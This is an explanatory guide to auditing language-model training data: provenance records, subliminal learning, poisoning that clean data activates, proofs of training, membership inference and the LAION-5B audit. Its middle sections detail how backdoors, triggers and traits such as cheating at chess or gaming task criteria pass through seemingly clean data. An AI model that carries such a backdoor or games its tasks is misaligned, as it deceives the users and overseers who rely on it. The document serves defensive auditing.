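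To decide that, the auditor has to find out who wrote the original and whether the sites disclose it. Agency stories normally name the agency, which can confirm that it wrote them. The newspapers will also have years of other reporting in older snapshots, whereas sites built for a campaign often appear together and publish little else. These signs aren't conclusive. The Chinese government's scripts appeared in real newspapers, including commercial ones, so an auditor who only checked that the publications and their readers were real would have missed them.

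Timing is especially unreliable evidence of coordination. *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media via causal inference* used the order in which outlets published quotations to estimate who influenced whom. For Radio Echo Moscow, an independent station, it attributed 24.7% of the quotations that followed state media to the state media's influence, close to the 24.2% average for other Russian outlets. The station used the same sources and covered the same topics as the other outlets, so an auditor who relied on timing could have grouped it with the state channels.

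An auditor can measure how often the procedure raises false alarms by running it on claims that nobody has a reason to plant. Waight and colleagues used football and the weather as their non-political comparison. If 400 sites with the same football result also trace back to three origins, they probably took it from a news agency, and a low number of origins is not enough evidence that the sealant claim was planted.

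## Tracing inherited datasets and machine-written text

Tracing a claim to its origin usually depends on web addresses and capture dates. Inherited documents often lack them, and machine-written documents never had them. These two groups make up a billion of the invented corpus's 10 billion documents, and an auditor can trace them only as far back as the records go.

### The Data Provenance Initiative's audit

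In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, lawyers and machine-learning researchers checked how good such records are (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023). They traced 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular collections, which developers use mainly for fine-tuning. For each dataset, annotators gathered every licence listed in its paper, in the collection and on three sites that host or list datasets. They then looked for a licence the creators had given the data itself, since a licence in a software repository may cover only the code. If they found several, they classified the dataset by the strictest. Volunteers also went through about 500 papers to find where the text originally came from.

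The sites listed no licence for about 70% of the datasets. After the annotators' search, only 31% still had none.

| Site | No licence listed | Category differs from the audit's | Wrong, among the licences listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 57% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 65% | 54% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 46% | 14% |

The last column is calculated from the paper's counts. The paper's summary gives an error rate above 50%. That is true of both GitHub and Hugging Face if missing licences count as errors, but only of Hugging Face if they don't. More than half of the wrong labels on Hugging Face were on datasets for which the annotators could find no data licence. Mahari and colleagues think contributors often mistook the code's licence for the data's.

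The team checked licences and attribution, not whether anybody had planted text. A correctly licensed dataset from a well-known creator can still contain 250 planted documents. The results still matter to an auditor because a dataset can lose its sources in the same way as its licence. Mahari and colleagues say that the original sources are often lost after several rounds of repackaging, and they traced 7% of the datasets to unidentified web pages. If each repackaging kept the source of 90% of documents, 73% would still have a source after three rounds.

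### What suppliers are asked to disclose

Several standard forms set out what a supplier should disclose. A datasheet covers why the creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, what it is for, and how they distribute and maintain it. Data cards present similar facts as a structured summary. Writing these by hand for hundreds of datasets takes a lot of work, so Mahari and colleagues built a tool that generates a "data provenance card", a searchable file of each dataset's creators, sources, licences, languages and dates. Anyone who merges two collections can join their cards.

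The Data & Trust Alliance, a business consortium, has drawn up provenance standards for companies that acquire data. The Open Source Initiative's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* lists their eight areas as source, lineage, legal rights, privacy, recency, data type, intended use and restrictions. According to the CDP Institute, a trade body, the supplier must name the legal entity that created the data even if another organisation issues the dataset. OASIS, a standards organisation, is preparing a formal version, and its *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) announced that the first draft was open for public review until 12 June.

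An auditor can check some of these answers but has to take others on trust:

| What the supplier states | How to check it | What stays on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Look up the address and date in a public archive | Who wrote the text, and why |
| Lineage | Compare the files with the earlier dataset and rerun a step | Steps that the supplier left out |
| Legal rights | Read the licence on the creator's own site | Whether the creator had those rights to give |
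| Recency | Look for references to later events | The exact date |
| Data type and method | Inspect the files and ask for generation records | Whether a person wrote text that has no such record |
| Intended use and restrictions | Compare them with the contract | Whether earlier holders respected them |

None of the eight areas covers planted text, so the auditor still has to examine the sources. The auditor should ask for document identifiers and file hashes, because software can look up a million addresses but nobody can check a description such as "news articles, 2019 to 2023".

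### Records for machine-written text

A machine-written document starts with somebody running a model, so the record of that run has to do the job of an archive record. The log entry for a rewritten page, described earlier, included its parent document, the model and the prompt. A fuller entry would look like this:

```
record=b317  step=generate  model_hash=e41a...  base=M2  version=2.1
system_prompt=sp_07  prompt=qa_v3  seed_documents=41c7
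temperature=0.7  random_seed=88
filter=f12  candidates=4  kept=1  out_hash=1d90...
```

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions the model receives before each request. It affects the output without appearing in it, so the developer has to save it separately. Seed documents are the texts the model worked from. The filter entry matters because choosing one answer out of four also shapes the data, and somebody could use it to favour a company or an opinion.

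A developer who uses another company's model over the internet can't hash its weights, so the next best record is the provider's exact version name and the date of each request, since the provider may change the model but keep the same name. Inherited datasets need the same records if a model wrote them. Mahari and colleagues classed 45.5% of the datasets limited to non-commercial or academic use as synthetic, compared with 12.8% of those that allow commercial use.

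An auditor who reads the text without these records might catch false claims and crude propaganda, but could miss traits that a model passes on through text unrelated to those traits.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with openly available models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They gave a "teacher" model a system prompt saying that it loved a certain animal, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. Software discarded any answer that contained anything besides numbers and separators. The team then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same model without the system prompt, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.

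One student model was trained on 10,000 lists of numbers from a teacher model whose favourite animal was the wolf. After training, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers to questions about animals, up from 8.9% before, an increase nobody would have predicted from reading the lists.

The effect was fragile. When the researchers removed the system prompt used during the student's training, the rate fell to 12.9%. The effect also depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. It weakened with too few or too many added weights, and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. The Llama 3.1 models didn't show it at all. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA.

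That conclusion now looks too strong. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced the effect while training all the weights of a small model. The traits can also be more worrying than a fondness for wolves. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, passed on a backdoor, a habit of cheating and a skill:

| What the student trained on | What the teacher passed on | Student's result | Comparison |
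|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 lists of numbers | Answering in French if the prompt contains a female name | 23.5% of such prompts | 0.0% with male names |
| 100,000 lists of numbers | Cheating in a chess game | 58.3% of games | 10.9% before training |
| 11,000 answers to ordinary instructions | Counting letters in a list of words | 59.8% correct | 27.3% before training |

In the first two experiments, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than the text. The letter-counting student learned from the text alone. The researchers had removed every answer with words related to counting letters or spelling, so an auditor who read all 11,000 answers would have found nothing about letter counting.

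### Does the student need the same base model?

Subliminal learning would be much less of a problem if it worked only between copies of one model. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls passed between models with the same base, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. One explanation, from *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), is that the teacher's number lists are close to noise, shaped by details of its internal structure, so a student can connect that noise to the right trait only if its own structure is nearly the same.

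Tang and colleagues found that transfer is weaker and rarer when teacher and student have different base models, but still possible. They trained many students and counted how many ended up favouring the teacher's animal more than any control student did. With small Pythia models, 97% of students that shared the teacher's base model passed this test, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points. When teacher and student had different starting weights and had read their pretraining data in a different order, 19% passed. The median increase among those was 0.8 points, but the largest was 61.1. The largest increases in this second group often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, which a developer would probably notice.

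Transfer between different models was more reliable in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and the teacher supplies only its probabilities for each next token. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. Because the student wrote all the generated text, a log that lists only documents and their authors would omit the teacher. The auditor should ask for a list of every model that supplied text, scores or probabilities.

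Scrambling the data may not prevent the transfer either. Earlier studies of larger models found that shuffling the teacher's numbers removed most of the effect. But when Tang and colleagues replaced every number with a random one, keeping only how often the teacher had started its answers in each way, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

They also found that two teachers with similar preferences could pass them on to very different degrees, depending on how their own training documents had expressed the preference. An auditor therefore needs to know what the generating model was trained on, because testing its opinions is only a partial substitute. This is a reason to record the model's base and fine-tuning data along with its name for the 0.4 billion machine-written documents in the invented corpus. However, all these experiments involved fine-tuning,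 so they don't show whether the effect would survive among trillions of tokens of other text.

### Clean data that activates poisoned data

An auditor could instead train a test model on each dataset and see whether its behaviour changes. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show in *Homeopathic Learning* that a dataset can pass this test and still change a model's behaviour when mixed with other data. They told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, each in response to a prompt containing the name Michael. A student model trained on these lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 clean lists, which the same teacher wrote without the German instruction in response to prompts with other names or no name. A student trained on the mixture answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

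The extra training wasn't the cause. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the mixture still produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced it at most 4.0% of the time. When the team held the total at 30,000 lists, the rate peaked at 58.7% with 30% of them poisoned, and was zero when all or none were poisoned.

The effect extends beyond number lists. In another experiment, the poisoned data was 600 examples of bird names that had gone out of use since 1838. Training on these examples alone made a model sound like someone from the 19th century in at most 10.0% of its answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 examples of bird names still in use raised the rate to 71.9%. An auditor who read either dataset would have seen ordinary questions about birds with plausible answers.

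A third experiment used examples of a model gaming the stated criteria of harmless tasks, each with a system prompt that asked for this behaviour. Training on 970 of these examples raised the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions under that prompt from 4.3% to 6.7%. Replacing four-fifths of the examples with clean ones that had an ordinary system prompt raised the share to 15.7%.

Clarke and colleagues suggest a simple explanation. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name Michael) always appear together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. It tends to credit the task, which doesn't come up in ordinary conversation. Clean lists show that the task often appears without German, which leaves the name. In their formula, the share of the trait that the student shows when it sees the trigger is

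L = 1 / (1 + c/x + c/(a + my))

Here x is the number of poisoned examples, y is the number of clean ones, and m measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to linking the trait with the task and with the trigger. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 to illustrate. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 3%. Adding 100,000 perfectly matched clean examples raises it to 76%, while any amount of unrelated data leaves it at 3%. With only 250 poisoned examples, L can't exceed about 14%, however much clean data is added.

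The formula fits the overall pattern, but the team calls it a hypothesis. It doesn't explain why one of their models learned German without any clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned lists. The language experiments used two small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and didn't include pretraining. Souly and colleagues found that clean data made little difference to their pretraining backdoors, so the effect of clean data probably depends on the kind of poison.

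### Auditing the mixture

An auditor can't approve a set of datasets by approving each one separately. Suppose one supplier's question-and-answer dataset passes every test, and the developer later adds a similar one from another supplier. Even if the second dataset is clean, it could activate a backdoor in the first. An approval should therefore specify the exact mixture it covers and lapse when the developer adds or removes a dataset.

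An auditor can't test every combination of datasets, because 30 datasets can form more than a billion. The auditor can instead test the planned mixture, starting with groups of datasets that share a task and format, since closely matched clean data had the strongest effect. Within each group, software can search for features that occur in only one source, such as a name, a template or a system prompt, because any of these could act as a trigger. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from their number lists, the German answers disappeared in all nine versions they tried. They suggest removing or standardising such features before mixing, but they haven't tested this as a defence.

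The auditor then fine-tunes a trial model on the mixture and asks it unrelated questions with and without each suspicious feature. The trial should use the base model the developer will train, because a different one might not pick up the same traits. Shrinking the data to save money is also risky. Clarke and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model needed about 500 poisoned lists to learn German, so if a mixture held 5,000, a 1% sample would contain about 50 and the trial would probably miss the poisoning.

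This is practical for post-training data. A full trial for pretraining would cost as much as training the model, so the auditor has to rely more on knowing where each part of the data came from.

### Tracing the 0.6 billion inherited documents

For each inherited dataset in the invented corpus, the auditor lists everyone who held it, back to whoever first collected the text. At each handover, the auditor compares the files with what the previous holder published, using signed manifests where they exist. The auditor then draws a random sample of documents, traces their identifiers to the first capture, and compares the text with a copy in a public archive. If an identifier is missing, searching for a distinctive phrase may find the page, but the match could be another copy.

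Suppose the 0.6 billion documents come from four datasets, and the auditor traces 1,000 documents from each:

| Dataset | Documents | Sampled documents that match an archived original | Estimated total with an archived original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web text from a public maintainer | 300 million | 960 | 288 million |
| Repackaged collection of smaller datasets | 120 million | 410 | 49 million |
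| News articles bought from a publisher | 100 million | 50 | 5 million |
| Forum posts | 80 million | 700 | 56 million |

An estimated 398 million of the 0.6 billion documents (66%) are traceable, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. A simple average of the four samples, ignoring dataset size, would give 53%, which is too low because the largest dataset is also the easiest to trace.

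The other 950 news articles match the publisher's own files. Those files are weaker evidence than a public archive because the publisher could have changed them before the sale, but the auditor can question a named company about them. The report should list this group separately, with 66% of inherited documents traced to an archived original, 16% traced only to the seller's files, and 18% traced to neither.

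That last group is about 107 million documents, more than 400,000 times the strict detection target but only 1% of the corpus. A developer might reasonably decide to drop it, but would first have to trace all 0.6 billion documents with software, because the sample shows how many have no original but not which ones.

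## Verifying which data a model was trained on

A developer could pass every check described so far and then train on a different corpus, or on the audited corpus plus an undeclared dataset. An honest developer might also load an old copy of the data by mistake. The auditor therefore needs evidence that connects the finished model's weights to the declared data.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a proof of training data as evidence that a developer (the prover) can use to convince an auditor (the verifier) that a particular set of weights came from training on a particular dataset. The idea grew out of proof of learning, which lets developers show that they trained a model themselves and didn't steal it. A proof of learning only has to stop forgeries that take less compute than the original training. A developer who wants to hide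 data might use far more, so a proof of training data has to resist any computationally feasible forgery.

A government could try to verify a model's training data by repeating the whole training run, but doing this routinely would require spending as much on computing as all AI developers combined. The weights probably wouldn't match exactly either, because hardware introduces small random differences into the arithmetic.

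### The training transcript

In Choi and colleagues' scheme, the developer hands over a training transcript. It contains the data, the order in which the model trained on it, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The text the model trained on between two checkpoints is called a segment.

To check a segment of training between two consecutive checkpoints, the auditor loads the first checkpoint, trains on the listed documents and measures the distance between the resulting weights and those in the second checkpoint. The auditor then divides this distance by how far the weights moved during the original segment. A small ratio is consistent with hardware noise, while a large one suggests that the developer's training differed from what was reported.

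Retraining a segment costs as much as training it did, so the auditor can afford only a few. For the rest, Choi and colleagues found a cheaper test, based on the fact that a language model briefly memorises what it has just read. They measure this with

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out documents − loss on d

Here d is a document, W is a checkpoint, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts the text. The held-out documents come from the same corpus, but the developer keeps them out of training. If their average loss is 3.2 and the orchard's pruning page has a loss of 3.0, M is 0.2. The auditor calculates M at the checkpoints just before and after the training segment that supposedly contained the page. A jump in M suggests that the model was trained on the page during that segment, although the test is much more reliable when averaged over many documents.

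Researchers trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on 8.8 billion tokens of web text in 18 segments. On average, the model's memorisation of a segment peaked at the checkpoint saved immediately after training on it. They saw the same pattern in published checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, with up to 1 billion parameters. The pattern was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training, when each update changes the weights less.

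The auditor can use the same measurements to put an upper limit on how much of a segment the developer secretly skipped. The auditor first finds the jump in M that 10% of held-out documents fall below. Skipped documents should behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of them should also fall below it. If 2% of all the segment's documents do, the developer can have skipped at most about 20% of the segment. In tests on GPT-2, this method distinguished honest segments from ones with as little as 5% of the data missing, using a 1% sample.

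### Fixing the order of the data

A dishonest developer might try to construct a false transcript that leads to the real weights. They could start from weights that are already close to the finished ones, or write and arrange documents so that each update moves the model in the desired direction. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues require the developer to derive both the starting weights and the order of the data from a single seed:

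seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

The developer uses a cryptographic hash function H to compute a seed from the documents, d₁ to dₐ, and a random number r. The seed sets the order of the training data, and changing r lets the developer run the same data in a different order. Changing one letter of one document also changes the seed, which reshuffles the whole corpus. The developer can't tailor a document to a particular moment in training because they don't know when the model will read it until the dataset is final. The auditor needs only the documents' hashes to recompute the seed.

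To check that the developer used this order, the auditor samples documents from a segment and counts how many show a larger jump in M than the median document in the corpus. If the order is false, about half will, and the probability that at least 600 of 1,000 will is less than one in a billion.

The scheme doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at problems, because the model produces that text during training, so nobody can set its order in advance.

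The team also tried to defeat their own tests by joining the first part of one GPT-2 training run to the later part of another, as a developer might do to hide the second model's earlier training data. The weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no sign of having memorised the first run's data. Inventing checkpoints in between smoothed out the jump, but those checkpoints hadn't memorised the text they had supposedly just been trained on.

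### The chance of catching undeclared documents

Memorisation tests work only on documents the auditor knows about, so they can't reveal extra ones. When Choi and colleagues secretly enlarged one training segment by 50% with similar web text, or by 5% with code from GitHub, the memorisation test did not detect the addition. However, the weights moved unusually far during that segment, and retraining the segment revealed the difference.

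Smaller additions are much harder to catch. The team says an efficient verifier is "near certain" to miss a dataset that differs from the declared one in only a few data points. They say their method also can't yet detect inserted backdoors.

The paper's lowest estimate for verification is 1.3% of the original training compute. This covers four sets of loss measurements, each on 1% of the data, using a third of the compute needed to train on the same text. It doesn't include retraining any segments, and retraining 1% of them would add about another 1% of the original training compute.

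Suppose training on the invented corpus is divided into 1,000 segments of 10 million documents each, and the auditor retrains ten chosen at random. If all the undeclared documents are in one segment, the auditor has a 1% chance of retraining it. To have a 95% chance, the auditor would have to retrain 950 segments. If the full training run cost $2.75 million, the estimate for the largest Olmo 3 model, retraining ten segments would cost about $27,500 and retraining 950 would cost about $2.6 million.

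An auditor who retrains the right segment may still miss the undeclared data. The strict target of 250 documents comes to 420,000 tokens, or 0.0042% of a 10-billion-token segment. That is about 1,200 times smaller than the 5% addition the team detected, and hardware noise could easily hide it. If the developer put one undeclared document in each of 250 segments, the auditor would have about a 94% chance of retraining at least one of those segments, but would then have to detect the effect of one document in 10 million.

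Bit-for-bit replay, which OPEN-1B allows, would solve the noise problem, because even one extra document would almost certainly change the retrained weights. The auditor would then have a 1% chance of catching documents hidden in one segment, up from nearly zero. As with sampled documents, the auditor should choose the segments only after the developer has committed to the transcript.

### Cryptographic proofs

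A developer that refuses to show an auditor its data and weights can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince the auditor that a statement about them is true without revealing them. In principle, the statement could cover every step of training, so training on even one undeclared document would make the proof fail.

The difficulty is the amount of computation required. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system, Kaizen, needs 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image model with 10.1 million parameters. At that speed, proving the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 run would take about six months, assuming each step took no longer for GPT-2, which has 12 times as many parameters. Recent projects have reduced the computation by proving less.

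*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* comes closest to proving full training. It covers LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only a few added weights. The proof shows that training started from known weights, used only examples from a committed dataset and followed the declared settings at every step. When the researchers altered the learning rate partway through, the proof failed immediately. The proof can also show that the developer stayed within a quota, such as a maximum number of medical examples, without revealing which examples were used.

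Proving 10,000 steps one after another at the faster rate in the table below would take about 47 hours, but an auditor can check the final proof in a fifth of a second. The proof system also needs simplified arithmetic, which made the models slightly worse at predicting text. The paper says that proving updates to all of a model's weights still takes a lot of computation, so the method is far from practical for pretraining.

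In *ZKPROV*, Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025) describe a system that they say binds a fine-tuned model to a dataset without proving the training steps. An authority such as a hospital signs a description of its dataset, and the developer commits to the difference between the model's weights before and after fine-tuning. The developer then combines that difference with numbers derived from the signed description and proves that the calculation is correct. But the calculation works for any difference in weights, so a developer with a genuine signature could apparently fine-tune on other text and still produce a valid proof.

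In Liang and colleagues' method, the developer commits to a model, the auditor chooses some text, and the developer proves what loss the model has on it. Because the commitment comes first, the developer can't swap in a model that does better on that text. The proof doesn't show how the model was made.

| System | Model | Time to produce a proof | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Language models with small LoRA add-ons | About 17 or 31 seconds per training step, depending on the add-on's size | Each update followed the declared settings and used committed examples |
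| ZKPROV | Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 800 medical examples | 0.8 to 1.5 seconds in two tables, 122 seconds in another | The dataset's description has a valid signature, and the calculation on the weights is correct |
| zkLLMPoT | 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 41 to 59 seconds | A committed model has a stated loss on chosen text |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds | The same |

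These times may be inaccurate. Namazi and colleagues report exactly the same times for adding layers as for adding datasets, so at least one set is probably a mistake. Liang and colleagues added up separate measurements of a model's components on artificial 512-token inputs, and didn't time a complete proof for a real model. Trusted hardware requires much less computation, but the auditor has to trust the chip.

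### A valid proof for a poisoned corpus

Suppose researchers overcome these limits and a developer can prove every step of pretraining with little computation. If 250 of the 9 billion crawled pages in the invented corpus contain planted text, the developer's commitment includes those pages. The model trains on them in the declared order, the weights update as expected, and the proof is valid. The proof is strong evidence that the model trained on those pages, but it doesn't reveal that their text was planted.

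Unlike signed logs, such a proof would still expose a developer who trained on a source that appears in no record.

### Membership inference

If the developer won't provide a transcript or a proof, the auditor has to look for evidence in the model. Membership inference estimates whether a particular text was in the training data, usually from how well the model predicts it. The model may predict a text well because it memorised the text or because the text is easy to predict, as a standard software licence would be even if the model had never seen that copy.

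An auditor testing whether a model was trained on a particular text has to know how often the test wrongly flags text the model didn't train on. Measuring that rate requires documents that were certainly not in the training data but are otherwise just like those that were. Pages written after training ended were certainly not in the data, but they cover different events and may use different words. Unused pages from the same crawl are more similar, but the training data may contain copies of them.

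Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, show that a poor comparison can badly mislead. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on paraphrases of 7,000 real conversations between patients and doctors. They then ran a membership test, in which a lower score means that a text is more likely to be training data. The original conversations scored 0.411, while conversations written by ChatGPT, which the model hadn't seen, scored 0.115. The test therefore pointed to the wrong dataset, probably because ChatGPT's text is simpler and easier to predict.

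A developer can make the test much more reliable by setting aside a random sample of documents before training. In Choi and colleagues' scheme, these are the last documents in the order fixed by the seed, so the developer can't choose convenient ones. The auditor should first remove any that have near-copies in the training data. If the auditor then tests 300 of the remaining documents and gets no false alarms, the false-positive rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three.

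Even with a false-positive rate of 1%, a membership inference test would wrongly flag about 1,000 of 100,000 pages that were not in the training data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* cites research concluding that membership inference can neither reliably confirm nor refute the use of a specific record. The method is most useful when a developer denies using a text and has no trustworthy log in which an auditor could look it up.

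### Fingerprints of a whole dataset

Huang and colleagues propose testing for a whole dataset instead of individual records. Their method needs only ordinary access to the model and a sample of the suspected data. The auditor first gives the model blank or very general prompts, so that the prompts don't influence the subject, and then uses altered versions of its answers as new prompts. After collecting 2,000 answers, the auditor compares them with 2,000 documents from the suspected dataset:

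score = similarity of meaning / exp(k × difference in vocabulary)

The constant k sets how heavily differences in vocabulary count. The score is high only if both meaning and word choice are similar. In one test, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on court decisions from Delaware. The model's answers scored 0.708 against those decisions and 0.424 against decisions from Arizona, with 0.5 as the threshold for a match.

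Across models with 2.8 to 8 billion parameters, the method detected the dataset 95.62% of the time, with a false-positive rate of 4.38%. These figures are averages over a range of thresholds that the team selected using the same datasets. The tests included fine-tuning on paraphrased data and training one model to imitate another. The method also worked on a commercial model, GPT-4.1 nano, that had been fine-tuned on 3,000 medical examples.

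The false-positive rate is uncertain because the main results include only 27 comparisons with unrelated data, all drawn from three datasets. None crossed the threshold of 0.5, but by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 11%. The Pythia model also scored 0.668 against Delaware decisions it hadn't trained on. This helps an auditor who doesn't have the exact training documents, but it also means the auditor can't tell from a high score which collection of Delaware decisions the model was trained on.

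An auditor could use this test to find out whether a developer fine-tuned on a supplier's dataset without declaring it. It would be much less useful for finding poison inside a declared dataset, because altering 90 of 24,500 examples, as Sanderson and colleagues did, would hardly change the dataset's overall vocabulary or meaning.

### Tracing an output to documents

When a model produces something suspicious, the auditor can search the corpus for its source. Infini-gram, a search engine for training corpora, uses a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. All copies of a phrase are next to each other in the list, so software can find them by repeatedly halving the range left to search. The invented corpus of 10 trillion tokens takes about 44 halvings.

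The Allen Institute's OLMoTrace uses infini-gram to find long passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in its training data, and shows the documents that contain them. Outsiders can do this because the institute publishes its data. A developer with private data could build the same kind of index and let an auditor search it.

A match between a model's answer and a training document doesn't show that the document caused the answer. A common phrase may appear in thousands of documents, and the model may have learned the claim from a paraphrase that the search doesn't find. Some planted behaviour can't be traced by searching for the model's output. The gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiment was random, so searching for it would probably return nothing, although searching for the trigger phrase would return all the planted documents. In subliminal learning, the training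 data doesn't contain even the trait's name.

Training data attribution, the subject of *DataDignity* (2026), aims to identify the documents that influenced an answer, whether or not they share its wording. The most direct way to measure influence is to retrain the model without some documents and see what changes. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such method, Shapley values, which requires training the model several times on different subsets of the data. The paper says that attribution methods still need to use less computation and reflect more faithfully how the model works.

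### Investigating a suspected backdoor

Suppose a user reports that a coding agent downloads an outsider's script whenever a file path contains a certain company's name. The auditor would first search the corpus for that name, then examine everything else from the sites where it appears.

If the developer kept 1,000 checkpoints, the auditor can also find when the behaviour first appeared. Testing the middle checkpoint and repeatedly halving the range would take about ten tests, provided the behaviour persisted once learned. Since planted documents can accumulate throughout training, the auditor should search everything the model read up to that point, not just the last segment.

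The auditor could test whether the suspected documents caused the behaviour by training two small models, one with the documents and one without. If only the first has the backdoor, that is strong evidence that the documents caused it. If neither does, the documents may still be responsible, since Hu and colleagues' backdoor was much weaker in their smallest model than in their largest.

| Method | What the auditor needs first | What it adds to the investigation |
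|---|---|---|
| Training transcript | A suspected document or behaviour | When the model read the document, or when the behaviour appeared |
| Proof of a model's loss | The trigger and the expected output | Evidence that a committed model finds that output likely after the trigger |
| Membership inference | A suspected document | Weak evidence that the model trained on it |
| Distributional fingerprints | A sample of a suspected dataset | Evidence of fine-tuning on similar data |
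| Infini-gram and OLMoTrace | A trigger or a suspicious output | Documents that contain the same words |
| Training data attribution | A suspicious output | Documents that may have influenced it |

None of these methods helps much with a backdoor until somebody knows its trigger or suspects a particular source. The poisoned model behaves normally without the trigger, so there is no suspicious output to trace, and the auditor doesn't know which of 10 billion documents to test. Guessing the trigger is impractical if it could be any short phrase. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token sequences, and trying a million per second would take about 32 years.

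## Arranging independent access and wording the audit report

Most of the checks described so far need material that only the developer can provide, such as the log, the training text or checkpoints saved during training. Before promising the client anything, the auditor should find out how much of this material the developer will share. The claims the audit can support depend largely on that access: custody (the files hold what the crawler fetched), process (the developer applied the stated steps) or content (nobody planted text to change the model).

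### Six levels of access

| What the auditor sees | Custody | Process | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published summary | No support | No support | No support |
| Documentation | No support | Can expose contradictions | No support |
| Log only | Shows that the listed fetches exist in a public archive | Shows whether counts and scores agree | Finds captures from addresses already known to be bad |
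| Log with samples | Supports it for the sample, with a margin of error for the rest | Supports it for steps that treat each document separately | Sets an upper limit on recognisable planted text |
| Full corpus in a secure room | Supports it for every document that has an outside copy | Supports it if the auditor also gets the code and classifiers | Sets a lower limit and allows searches for coordinated text |
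| Open corpus | The same, and anyone can repeat the check | The same, if the code and classifiers are public too | The same, with many more people looking |

An auditor who has only a summary has nothing to check it against. Detailed documentation is more useful because the auditor can check whether its numbers agree. The published counts for Dolma 3, for example, left three billion documents unexplained. But a developer could still write consistent documentation for a pipeline it never ran.

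With the log alone, the auditor can confirm that Common Crawl captured the orchard's pruning page at the recorded second, but not that the developer's file still contains the page's text. Samples from the file let the auditor check this, and the developer has to hand over only the documents drawn. Samples are less useful for checking deduplication or a top-10% quality cutoff, because both depend on documents outside the sample.

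A secure room is a set of computers that the developer controls and keeps off the internet. The auditor brings in software and takes out only results that the developer has inspected. Looking up pages in an archive is awkward without a connection, but the auditor can bring in a copy of the archive's index, so the list of pages never leaves the room. The main weakness is that the auditor runs only the searches they think of, and nobody else can repeat them.

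An open corpus doesn't have that weakness, but none of the six levels shows which data a particular model trained on. The auditor also needs a training transcript or a proof to establish that.

### What outsiders found in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a public list of more than 5.8 billion links to images, with captions. Developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. LAION, the non-profit that maintains it, drew the links from Common Crawl and ran its own filters for illegal content before publishing the list.

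*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, December 2023) reported many hundreds of instances of known child sexual abuse material in the dataset. Thiel worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that had no part in building the dataset. His team compared fingerprints of the images with databases kept by child-protection organisations, then used classifiers and searches for similar images to find new candidates. The researchers never viewed the abusive images, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, and a Canadian child-protection centre confirmed matches where it could.

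404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that the team had more than 3,000 suspected instances and validated 1,008 links. That is about one link in 5.8 million, so a random sample of a million links would have had only a 16% chance of including at least one. The audit worked because the dataset was public and the auditors had a list of known material to match against it.

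LAION withdrew the dataset at once and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION (2024) reports that it matched the links against more than 16 million hashes from two child-protection organisations, along with Thiel's. It did not need to open any links because it had computed hashes of the original images in early 2023 to defend against the poisoning that Carlini and colleagues had described. LAION removed 2,236 links and concluded that current filters alone are "not reliable enough".

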